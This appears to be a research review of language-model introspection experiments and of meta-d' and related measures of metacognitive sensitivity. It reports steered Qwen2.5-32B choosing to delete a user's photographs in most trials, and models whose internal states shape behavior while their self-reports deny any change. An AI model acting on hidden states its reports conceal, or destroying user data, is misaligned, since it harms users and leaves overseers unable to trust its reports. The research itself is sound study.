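Confidence gives better evidence that something gets through. Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed on all 94 altered and all 96 control trials with usable answers, so its yes-or-no AUROC is exactly 0.5. But its average confidence in that answer was 0.86 on control trials and 0.62 on altered ones, and confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, this corresponds to

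$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(0.647)\approx 0.53.$$

A high threshold could hide this much sensitivity. If the model's false-alarm rate were one in 1,000, it would say yes on only about one altered trial in 190, so 94 trials without a yes would not be surprising.

The larger set of trials makes this explanation less likely. The published scores imply that Qwen said yes on about 2.5% of both kinds of trial in that set. With a $d'$ of 0.53, its hit rate should have been between 7 and 8%, but it was only 0.1 points above the false-alarm rate. These trials used several strengths of alteration, which may account for part of the gap. The confidence rating therefore seems to reflect something that the yes-or-no answer doesn't. This may not be knowledge of the alteration, because a model with disturbed activations might be less confident about anything, and Ferrara reports no comparison with random directions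 for confidence.

### A state that affects behavior but not the report

Three months later, Ferrara (2026) tried a more meaningful change in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other bodily sensations. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models worked on a neutral task, then asked them whether anything had changed. They could answer pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

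This design fixes several weaknesses of the first. The random vectors match the damage to within 3% in every model. Each model also answers twice about the same transcript, once with the vector re-applied to the earlier text and once without, so any difference between the answers comes from the internal state, not the words.

Qwen2.5-32B named the pain on none of 2,880 trials. For the smaller models, Ferrara compared 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, with 120 trials each. In 106 of them, the model never named the right emotion with the vector on a trial where it failed to without it. Yet a probe on the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy, which answers the objection about averaging over the prompt.

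The vector also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83% of trials with the pain vector and in 16 to 29% with a sadness vector.

"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. When models completed sentences beginning "I feel" with the vector active, they wrote words like "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. So a model with excellent introspective access might have good reason not to choose "pain". But it should at least have reported that something was different, and the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B reported no change all 17,640 times.

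A high threshold for reporting a state doesn't seem to be the reason either. In the smaller models, Ferrara also measured the probability of each possible answer and tried questions that offered two states without the option "nothing". Pain and sadness still weren't detectable beyond what the text revealed. Joy, calm and neutral topics such as music were detectable in the probabilities, mostly in Qwen. Most likely, the pain vector influences the models' choices through a pathway that doesn't affect their self-reports.

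### A signal that fades before the answer

*Latent Introspection* reports a much less clear-cut result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a close relative of that silent model. The researchers injected a concept into the middle third of the model's layers during a first turn with fixed text, switched the injection off, and then asked about it. They measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" rather than waiting for it to write an answer. The table shows the average probabilities with and without a document that explains how a language model could have access to its earlier states. The last column is only approximate because it treats these probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates.

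| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| Question and document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.2 |

When the model is given only the question, a researcher counting written answers would need roughly 39,000 of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference between 0.2% and 0.3%. The document did more than make the model more inclined to say yes, because lowering the threshold just enough to raise false alarms to 0.8% would have raised the hit rate to only about 1%.

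The researchers also applied the logit lens, which converts the activations at an earlier layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. Under injection, "yes" emerged around layer 48 and rose to nearly 100% between layers 58 and 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. Nobody has shown why it fell, but chatbot training may have taught the model to deny such things, which would fit the gates for "No" that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma. However, the last layers help produce the answer just as the earlier ones do, so a high score in the logit lens isn't an answer that the model formed and then withheld.

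Results varied greatly across 24 combinations of question and accompanying text. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked best. Average accuracy on injection and control trials was 68 to 84% for this question, and was highest when the accompanying text was a page of meaningless Latin filler. But a model may answer this question correctly because the concept is active, without noticing that it was injected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy on the original question from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model then said yes on 97% of control trials. A prompt that reveals the ability in one model can therefore make the test uninformative for another.

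The injection hardly affected the model's answers to questions with an obvious yes or no. Random noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for concepts. But on questions where the model was unsure, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability changed by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, it changed more on these questions than on the question about the injection, though not with the explanatory document.

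The model's activations also carried information about *which* concept the researchers had injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes 3.17 bits of information, and a multiple-choice question recovered up to 1.66 bits at layer 62. The prompt that produced this highest value was poetically worded, and yes-or-no detection under it was no better than chance. With that prompt, a researcher who asked only the yes-or-no question would have concluded that the model carried no information about the injection.

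### What a probe can show

Rubin and colleagues compared a probe with OLMo 3 32B's own answers on the same trials of their nine-sentence test, where chance is 11.1%.

| Stage of training | Injection at layer | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The last two rows describe the same model. A researcher who had tried only layer 6 would have thought the model rather poor at this task. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 after seeing results for many settings, so 89.6% is a best case, but it shows that the lower score isn't the model's limit.

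A probe does well above chance even on the untrained network, which has no knowledge to report. The probe result in the first row therefore isn't enough to show that the model knows the answer but can't report it.

The probe also had the advantage of training on 288 trials labeled with the right answer, while the model had to work out what the question meant without any examples. Probes can also learn something very specific. In further tests on random networks, the accuracy of probes trained on numbered sentences fell from 20.6–28.9% to about chance when the researchers removed the numbering.

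Even in a finished model, information can sit where the answer doesn't depend on it. Suppose an alteration changes the final token's activations at the last layer by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" changes by

$$\Delta g=(\mathbf{u}_{\text{yes}}-\mathbf{u}_{\text{no}})\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta},$$

where $\mathbf{u}_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{no}}$ are the fixed lists of numbers that turn activations into scores for the two words. A probe can use whatever direction $\mathbf{w}$ works best, and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ can be large when $\Delta g$ is zero. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers per token, so a randomly oriented change typically has only about a sixtieth of its length along any one direction. The alteration can be easy for a probe to find and still leave the answer almost untouched.

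A successful probe therefore shows that an alteration left a trace, and a null result would have been uninformative if the probe had failed. To show that the model uses the trace, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Zou and colleagues did this with their router heads by injecting a concept into one word and redirecting the heads' attention to another. On average, the models named the second word more often than any other answer. This result and the "none" answers that followed when the researchers reset the gates are much better evidence of blocked information than a probe can give, because the same information reaches the answer when the gates allow it.

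### Does training reveal an ability or install one?

If a model that reports nothing learns to report correctly after a little training, it may have had the ability all along. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained small Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had received an injection. On concepts not used in training, the accuracy of the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over layers and injection strengths. Each round of training used only 1,000 examples. The researchers conclude that training "unlocks" a capacity the model already had.

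This is plausible for the larger models, since the three- and eight-billion-parameter versions already scored 100% at their best setting before the extra training. The smallest model never scored above 15.4% at any setting, so there is no sign that it could do the task before then. Its activations probably contained a trace of the injection, as an untrained network's do, but it had to learn how to use that trace through training.

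Performance on a different task would be a better guide, because a model that had gained general access to its activations should improve there too. The researchers report that the smallest model's average accuracy at judging which of two injections was stronger rose from 30.2% to 52.2% without training on that task. Chance is 50%, so the average rose only to about chance. At its best setting, however, the trained model reached 100%, up from 49.9%, so some of what it had learned carried over. Training on random noise instead of concepts barely helped on the original task, where the model scored 14.9%.

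Other trained reporters detect a narrower range of states than their scores suggest. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect and name injected concepts. Before training, the models detected at most 8.1% of injections. Afterwards, they detected between 43.3% and 95.5% of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms. But when the researchers computed the concept vectors by other methods, Gemma 2 9B's detection rate depended on how similar the vectors' direction was to that of the training vectors. The rate was 91% for one similar kind and at most 9% for those that pointed in other directions, even though all the vectors had the same length. Ferrara's pain reporter made no errors on new tasks with the states it had trained on, but it mostly failed to report other states.

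Fonseca Rivera and Africa also examined what training had changed inside Gemma. A linear rule predicted how an injected vector would look by the last layer nearly as well in the original model as in the trained one. But the pattern it predicted for the original model didn't trigger a report in the trained model. They conclude that training redirected an existing process towards a report rather than building a new one. If so, the original model already carried a trace of the injected vector, and training added the ability to report it.

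Improvement after a change of prompt is clearer evidence of a hidden ability than improvement after training, because the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. The document in *Latent Introspection* contained no worked examples that could have taught Qwen the task, so the higher accuracy must come from something the model could already do. Lindsey found that versions of some older Claude models did better after training to avoid refusals, which presumably taught them nothing about injections either. In Ferrara's first study, by contrast, the evidence that Qwen2.5-7B could verbally report an alteration comes from a copy trained on 400 alterations.

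## What does meta-d′ measure, and how is it calculated?

Confidence ratings can contain information that the answers don't. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing in its activations had changed, but it was less confident when something had. To find out how informative these ratings are, a researcher has to measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a respondent's correct answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists call the answer a first-order (type 1) judgment and the confidence rating a second-order (type 2) judgment.

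In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings can distort a simple correlation between confidence and correctness. Task difficulty distorts it too, because confidence separates right from wrong answers better when the task is easier, even if the respondent is no better at monitoring itself.

To see why, suppose an ideal observer has to decide whether a pattern tilts left or right. As in the eye test, its evidence follows two bell curves with centres $d'$ apart, here one for each direction. It answers "right" if the evidence lies above the midpoint and "left" if it lies below, and it reports high confidence if the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the midpoint. The table shows the results at two levels of difficulty. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher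 confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, if the observer can use a very fine confidence scale.

| $d'$ | Correct answers | Highly confident when correct | Highly confident when wrong | Correct answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 44.6% | 21.7% | 66% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 59.4% | 14.3% | 80% |

The observer monitors its answers equally well in both rows, since it follows the same rule and uses all its evidence. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better in the second row because the curves are further apart. Evidence for the correct side therefore tends to lie further from the midpoint, while misleading evidence rarely lies far on the wrong side. If the task were impossible, every answer would be a guess, and no observer could tell which guesses were right.

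In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed meta-d′, the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence pattern. For example, a respondent might have a $d'$ of 2 but be highly confident on 44.6% of its correct answers and 21.7% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1 would show the same pattern, so the respondent's meta-d′ is 1. Dividing meta-d′ by $d'$ gives the M-ratio, which is 0.5 here. An ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1 whether the task is hard or easy.

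### From a table of ratings to meta-d′

The calculation starts with a table that counts how often each combination of stimulus, answer and confidence occurred. If the respondent with a $d'$ of 2 completed 1,000 trials, its table would look like this:

| | "Left", high | "Left", low | "Right", low | "Right", high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left tilt shown | 188 | 233 | 62 | 17 |
| Right tilt shown | 17 | 62 | 233 | 188 |

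Leaving confidence aside, the respondent was right on 421 of 500 trials of each kind, which gives a $d'$ of 2 and a criterion $c$ of 0.

The researcher then treats confidence as an attempt to detect correct answers. A type 2 hit is a correct answer with high confidence, and a type 2 false alarm is a wrong answer with high confidence. The type 2 hit rate is therefore 188/421, or 44.7%, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is 17/79, or 21.5% (both differ slightly from the exact percentages because the counts are rounded). Plotting one rate against the other gives a point on the type 2 ROC, a curve that shows how the two rates change as the researcher varies what counts as high confidence. A confidence scale with more levels gives more points. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) gives an example with three levels, in which a participant gave the top rating to 100 of 170 correct "S1" answers and 3 of 18 wrong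 ones. The participant gave one of the top two ratings to 150 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The first point therefore has a hit rate of 58.8% and a false-alarm rate of 16.7%, and the second has a hit rate of 88.2% and a false-alarm rate of 55.6%.

The area under this curve is the type 2 AUROC, which is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness. The last column of the first table gives this area as a percentage. The area is a good measure of metacognitive sensitivity, but it depends on $d'$, so Maniscalco and Lau look for the $d'$ that would produce the observed curve.

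It might seem simplest to assume one bell curve for the evidence behind correct answers and another for wrong ones, but this would be a mistake. The evidence behind wrong "right" answers, for instance, is only the part of the left-tilt curve that lies above the criterion, and a slice of a bell curve is not a bell curve. The calculation uses the slices instead. If $c_2$ is the point beyond which the respondent gives a "right" answer high confidence, the type 2 rates for "right" answers are

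$$H_2=\frac{\Phi(d'/2-c_2)}{\Phi(d'/2-c)},\qquad F_2=\frac{\Phi(-d'/2-c_2)}{\Phi(-d'/2-c)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The top of each fraction is the chance that the evidence passes the confidence threshold, and the bottom is the chance that it passes the criterion. With $d'=1$, $c=0$ and $c_2=1$, the formulas give 44.6% and 21.7%.

"Left" answers have mirror-image formulas and their own confidence threshold. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, explain why it helps to analyze the two kinds of answer separately. A respondent with a $d'$ of 2 and confidence thresholds one unit from the midpoint on either side has an overall type 2 hit rate of 59% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. If a second respondent has the same $d'$ but thresholds 1.5 units away for one answer and 0.76 for the other, its false-alarm rate is still 14%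 but its hit rate is 54%. Someone who looked only at the overall rates would conclude that the second respondent had poorer insight, when it only requires more evidence to be confident in one answer than in the other.

Many respondents also favor one answer, so the ideal observer needs a comparable response bias. Maniscalco and Lau keep the relative criterion

$$c'=\frac{c}{d'}$$

the same for the respondent and the ideal observer. In their example, a respondent has a $d'$ of 3 and a criterion of 1, so $c'$ is one third. For an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1, the matching criterion is 0.33. Keeping the criterion itself at 1 would put it well beyond the centre of the right-hand curve, which is at 0.5, and the observer would look far more biased than the respondent.

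All that remains is to find the meta-d′ and confidence thresholds that make the observed ratings most likely. A computer tries different values and maximizes

$$\log L=\sum_{y,s,r} n(y,s,r)\,\log P(y\mid s,r),$$

where $n(y,s,r)$ is the number of trials with confidence $y$, stimulus $s$ and answer $r$, and $P$ is the probability that the ideal observer would give that rating after that stimulus and answer. For the 1,000 trials above, the best value is about 1. If meta-d′ were 0.5 or 1.5, the ratings would be more than 50 times less likely, even with the best possible thresholds. If it were 2, they would be about ten million times less likely, so the respondent's confidence clearly falls short of its performance on the task.

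### Sensitivity, calibration and efficiency

A respondent can be well calibrated and have no metacognitive sensitivity. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who reports the year's average chance of rain every day. The forecasts are correct on average but don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A respondent can also be badly overconfident yet give ratings that perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones. An example is someone who is right 70% of the time and reports 99% confidence on every correct answer and 95% on every wrong one.

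Meta-d′ measures sensitivity and is, in principle, unaffected by calibration, because the fit lets the confidence thresholds lie anywhere. The M-ratio measures metacognitive efficiency, which is how sensitive a respondent's confidence is relative to what their performance would allow. If two respondents both have a meta-d′ of 1, but one has a $d'$ of 1 and the other a $d'$ of 2, their confidence separates right from wrong answers equally well, but only the first respondent's confidence does this as well as an ideal observer's would at the same $d'$.

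The best measure depends on the purpose. Fleming considers meta-d′ or the type 2 AUROC sufficient for testing whether a respondent has any metacognition at all. He recommends the M-ratio for comparing groups that differ in how well they do the task. Someone deciding whether to act on a particular answer also needs to know how well calibrated the respondent's confidence is, which none of these measures shows.

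### What ratios below and above 1 can mean

The usual explanation for an M-ratio below 1 is that some evidence gets lost between the decision and the rating. Maniscalco and Lau simulated this with 10 million trials at a $d'$ of 2. The simulated observer based its decisions on its evidence, but based its confidence ratings on a copy of that evidence with added noise (standard deviation 1). Its meta-d′ was 1.07, so its M-ratio was 0.54. But they point out that other mechanisms could produce the same result, because meta-d′ describes a pattern of ratings and doesn't explain it. For example, a respondent whose standard for "high confidence" drifts during the experiment would also score below 1, even if no evidence were lost.

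An M-ratio above 1 means that the confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers better than expected from the respondent's $d'$. This may happen when new evidence affects the rating after the answer is final, since people sometimes press a key and realize a moment later that it was the wrong one. Dayan simulated such respondents with a $d'$ of 1, and the M-ratio was 1.7 when confidence drew on a little extra evidence and 4.5 when the extra evidence was good.

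A mixture of easy and hard trials can also raise the M-ratio above 1. Suppose half the trials are impossible ($d'=0$) and half are very easy ($d'=4$), and the observer again reports high confidence when the evidence is more than one unit from the midpoint. It is right on 73.9% of trials, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.28. It is highly confident on 67.7% of its correct answers and 30.6% of its wrong ones, which corresponds to a meta-d′ of about 1.60. The M-ratio is therefore 1.25, even though confidence and answers are based on the same evidence.

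Mixed difficulty is therefore a particular problem when testing introspection. If some questions are visibly harder than others, a respondent can base its confidence on how hard each question looks, and an outside observer who sees only the questions can do the same.

The M-ratio is also unreliable when $d'$ is close to zero, because $d'$ is its denominator. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had a $d'$ of zero, so its M-ratio is undefined.

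### How many trials does it take?

The 1,000 trials in the example above are enough to show that the respondent is inefficient but not to measure its efficiency precisely. The 95% interval for meta-d′ runs from about 0.65 to 1.35, which puts the M-ratio between 0.33 and 0.68. With 100 trials in the same proportions, the interval for meta-d′ would include both 0 and 2, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the confidence ratings were worthless or ideal. A finer confidence scale would help somewhat.

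*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) found the same problem in real data from the Confidence Database, a public collection of 145 studies. Even among participants with a $d'$ above 0.5 and at least 400 trials, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the figures were 4% and 10%.

Guggenmos also simulated people who took the same test twice. With 400 to 600 trials, their two M-ratios correlated at about .8 if they answered 80% of trials correctly, but only at about .4 if they answered 60% correctly. He recommends at least 400 trials and a task on which people answer about 80% of trials correctly. M-ratios also seem to be more reliable when participants give their answer and their confidence in a single response. In studies that did this, M-ratios from the two halves of a person's data correlated at .83 on average,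 compared with .51 when participants rated their confidence afterwards. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but both halves came from the same experiment.

The M-ratio is much less reliable when the tests take place on different days. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, used data from 70 people who did the same task on six days. The M-ratio's reliability between days was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, compared with 0.84 for $d'$ with 400. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that researchers should be wary of ranking individuals by their M-ratios.

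Rahnev found much higher reliability within a session. All 17 measures had a split-half correlation above .83 with 100 trials, although the average with 50 trials was only .42. This increase is larger than the standard formula for the effect of test length (Spearman–Brown) predicts, since doubling the number of trials should raise a correlation of .42 to about .60. Extreme values in the shortest tests may explain part of the difference, but I would not assume that 100 trials are enough when planning a study.

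### Fleming's hierarchical version

Researchers studying a group don't need a precise estimate for each person. The older approach was to fit each person's M-ratio separately and then compare the averages, which gives an unreliable estimate from a few noisy trials as much weight as a precise one. Separate fits also cause problems when a response category, such as high-confidence errors, has no trials. Researchers therefore add a small number to every count, which can bias the result when there are few trials.

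Fleming's method estimates everyone at once. It assumes that people's M-ratios vary around a group average,

$$\log M_s\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2),$$

where $M_s$ is the M-ratio of person $s$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the group. The logarithm treats a doubling and a halving as equally large departures from 1. The method begins with a broad prior assumption about $\mu$, centred on an M-ratio of 1, and uses the counts to update it. A person with few or erratic ratings has little influence on the group average, and their own estimate moves towards it. The result is a range of plausible values for the group, and empty cells need no padding.

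Fleming tested the method on simulated groups of 20 people whose true M-ratio he knew. With fewer than about 200 trials per person, fitting each person separately too often led to the false conclusion that the group's M-ratio differed from its true value. The hierarchical method kept these errors at an acceptable rate with as few as about 50 trials. Applied to real data from a perceptual task, it gave a lower M-ratio for seven patients with damage to the front of the brain than for 19 healthy people. The estimate's range was wider for the patients because there were fewer of them.

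The method is less suitable for studying individuals. Fleming warns against using individual estimates in an ordinary significance test, because each person's estimate depends on everyone else's. Guggenmos adds that individual estimates from separately fitted studies are not comparable, because each fit pulls them towards its own study's average.

### Does the M-ratio really remove the effect of the task?

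The M-ratio should stay the same when only the difficulty of the task changes, but Guggenmos found that across the Confidence Database it fell slightly, by 0.08 for each additional unit of $d'$. Subtracting $d'$ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it gave a larger fall of 0.17. Some of this relationship might be real, for example if a demanding task leaves people less attention for monitoring themselves, but he argues that anyone who claims the measure is independent of performance has to show it.

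Rahnev compared people's scores on harder and easier versions of the same tasks. He also recoded their ratings so that the same person appeared less or more confident overall. The table shows how much the average score changed, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| Measure | Easier task | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| Meta-d′ minus $d'$ | −0.58 | +0.43 |
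| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 |

The M-ratio thus removes most of the effect of difficulty but slightly overcorrects. It also depends on confidence, though only a little, and this matters if one group simply gives higher ratings than another. Rahnev therefore suggests checking such results with meta-noise, a measure based on an explicit model of how noise corrupts confidence, because confidence affects the two measures in opposite directions. He found no measure clearly better than the M-ratio overall and still recommends it as the default.

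He also concluded that all 17 measures are valid, but he tested validity in a narrow sense. He took real data, lowered the confidence rating on a few correct answers and raised it on a few wrong ones, and found that the scores fell. In one dataset, altering 6% of trials reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72. This shows that the measures respond to the link between confidence and correctness, but not where that link comes from, since a respondent who based confidence on how the question looked would pass the same test.

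The standard calculation can also mislead because it assumes equally wide bell curves for both stimuli. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer for whom one curve was about 1.4 times as wide as the other, with no noise added to its confidence. The standard calculation gave a $d'$ of 1.7 and a meta-d′ of 1.47, so this observer appeared slightly inefficient. When they analyzed the two answers separately, meta-d′ was 1.05 for one and 2.40 for the other, as if the observer had good insight into only one kind of answer. Equal curves can also look unequal when there is more noise in one kind of confidence rating.

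Confidence ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, the web page that provides the software, Maniscalco recommends assuming equal widths unless the researcher has measured them in another way, such as by changing how often each stimulus appears or how much each correct answer pays. Detection tasks seem especially prone to unequal widths, because the evidence on signal trials is more variable when the signal's strength varies between trials.

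Meta-d′ also requires a task with two possible stimuli and two possible answers. For a task with more options, such as finding the altered sentence among ten, Fleming suggests the type 2 AUROC, which again depends on the task's difficulty.

### Measuring confidence in bits

Dayan avoids most of these assumptions by asking how much a confidence rating reduces one's uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. His measure is

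$$\text{meta-}I=\mathcal{H}(A)-\mathcal{H}(A\mid C),$$

where $A$ is whether the answer is correct and $C$ is the confidence rating. If a share $p$ of answers is correct, the uncertainty is

$$\mathcal{H}(A)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit when $p$ is one half and 0 when the respondent is always right or always wrong. $\mathcal{H}(A\mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the rating is known.

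One participant in Dayan's data completed 998 trials of a tilt task:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 415 | 5 |
| Low confidence | 440 | 138 |

Overall, 855 answers were correct, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is 0.593 bits. This falls to 0.093 bits for high-confidence answers and rises to 0.793 bits for low-confidence ones. The average, weighted by how often each rating occurred, is 0.498 bits. Meta-$I$ is the difference between the overall uncertainty and this average, which is 0.094 bits when calculated from unrounded values. Knowing the confidence rating therefore removes about 16% of the uncertainty.

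Like meta-d′, this measure of sensitivity depends on the task. Dayan converts it into a measure of efficiency in two ways. One divides it by the value that an ideal observer with the same $d'$ would achieve, much as the M-ratio does. The other divides it by $\mathcal{H}(A)$, the total uncertainty, which gives the 16% above. The second is more informative when confidence is based on evidence that the respondent didn't use to answer. In the simulation with an M-ratio of 1.7, for example, confidence was better than expected from the respondent's $d'$ but still removed only 12% of the uncertainty.

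A respondent with an M-ratio of 0.5 conveys well under half the information that an ideal observer with the same $d'$ does. With two confidence levels, the ideal observer with a $d'$ of 2 in the first table conveys 0.085 bits per rating. The respondent with the same $d'$ and a meta-d′ of 1 conveys 0.022 bits, about a quarter as much.

Meta-$I$ also increases with finer ratings, if they are reliable. A person who can reliably tell an 82% chance of being right from an 88% chance knows more than someone who lumps the two together, but the finer scale would not normally raise that person's meta-d′. But this also means researchers can't directly compare meta-$I$ between studies that used different scales.

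Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, tested several related measures in a face-matching task and found that they largely agreed. Two of them also use the stimulus $S$ and the answer $R$:

$$\text{meta-}I'=I(R;C,S),\qquad \text{meta-}U=I(C;S,R),$$

where $I$ is the information that the quantities on either side of the semicolon give about each other. Fitousi states that the two are equal, and that both equal Dayan's measure when there are two stimuli and two answers. This isn't true in general. If an unbiased respondent with a $d'$ of 2 gives the same confidence rating every time, its ratings are useless, and both meta-$I$ and meta-$U$ are 0. But meta-$I'$ is 0.37 bits, because the answers still carry information about the stimuli. If the respondent instead reports high confidence whenever it answers "left" and low confidence whenever it answers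 "right", meta-$U$ reaches a full bit, although confidence says nothing about whether the answer is correct.

A third measure, meta-KL, compares the distribution of ratings for correct answers, $P$, with the distribution for wrong ones, $Q$:

$$\text{meta-KL}=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Fitousi presents it as a measure of efficiency, but for the ideal observer in the first table it rises from 0.19 bits at a $d'$ of 1 to 0.78 at a $d'$ of 2. It is really another measure of sensitivity. (Meta-J, the fourth measure, adds the same comparison in the opposite direction.)

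All these measures need a lot of data too, because chance patterns in a small sample look like information. With 100 trials and two confidence levels, random ratings would produce an average meta-$I$ of about 0.007 bits, a third of what the respondent with an M-ratio of 0.5 really conveys. With ten levels, the usual approximation gives about 0.065 bits, almost three times what that respondent conveys. Dayan corrects for this by shuffling the ratings among the trials, which shows how much apparent information arises by chance.

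## What has meta-d′ shown about language models?

The clearest results come from tasks with two possible answers, the kind meta-d′ was designed for. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three such tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models decided whether a sentence or fragment was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

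Each model judged one sentence per conversation, with 10,000 sentences for every task except sentiment. The sentiment task used 20,000 because the models got only about one answer in twenty wrong, and meta-d′ depends on comparing wrong answers with right ones.

| Task | Model | $d'$ | meta-d′ | M-ratio (95% interval) | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) | 0.87 |
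| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 (0.66–0.73) | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 (0.81–0.92) | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 (0.59–0.72) | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 (0.71–0.84) | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 (0.62–0.79) | 0.57 |
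| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 (0.58–0.81) | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were well above 0.5 and reliably below 1, so the models' confidence reflected much but not all of the evidence behind their answers. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changed from task to task, while its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87.

The two measures can also rank models in opposite ways. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean attribute this to Mistral's lower $d'$, which lowers its AUROC. But the difference in $d'$ probably explains less than half of the AUROC gap. With a very fine confidence scale, ideal observers with the same two meta-d′ values would have AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.77, a gap of 6 points instead of 14. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the models used the confidence scale. They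 used all five levels only in the sentiment task, and in the other tasks Mistral used little more than two. Coarse ratings lower the AUROC but in principle don't affect meta-d′.

The M-ratios may be somewhat too high, because mixing easy and hard trials raises the ratio, and some film-review fragments are plainly positive while others are barely so. GPT-5 also reasoned before answering, while DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, so comparing the two doesn't isolate differences in monitoring.

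In a second experiment, the prompt included a statement that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5 then gave that answer less often in every task. On the missing "the" task, its criterion was −1.43 when one answer was risky and 0.77 when the other was. The other two models shifted less, and in a few cases not at all. A sentence in the prompt can therefore move a model's criterion by more than two standard deviations, which can affect any test that counts how often a model answers yes.

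### A ratio that measured the wrong thing

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't have two fixed answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, studied open-ended factual questions, and the paper has changed a good deal between versions. Four small open models answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials in all. Cacioli didn't ask the models how confident they were, but used the average log probability of the $L$ tokens in each answer:

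$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i}).$$

The first version calculated M-ratios from these values by treating correct and wrong answers as the two stimuli, and high and low confidence as the two responses. The resulting $d'$ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what meta-d′ is supposed to measure. There is no first-order $d'$ to divide by, because a question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no equivalent of a left or right tilt.

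Suppose confidence follows one bell curve for correct answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The M-ratio is then 1 however far apart the curves are. If their centres are 2 standard deviations apart, $d'$ and meta-d′ are both 2. If they are only 0.2 apart, both are 0.2, and the M-ratio is still 1 even though confidence barely separates correct answers from wrong ones. Apart from noise, only a difference in the curves' widths can move the M-ratio away from 1. Cacioli later checked this and found that the models' M-ratios closely followed the relative widths of the curves (a rank correlation of .95). The second version of the paper, from July 2026, explains the mistake and drops the M-ratio.

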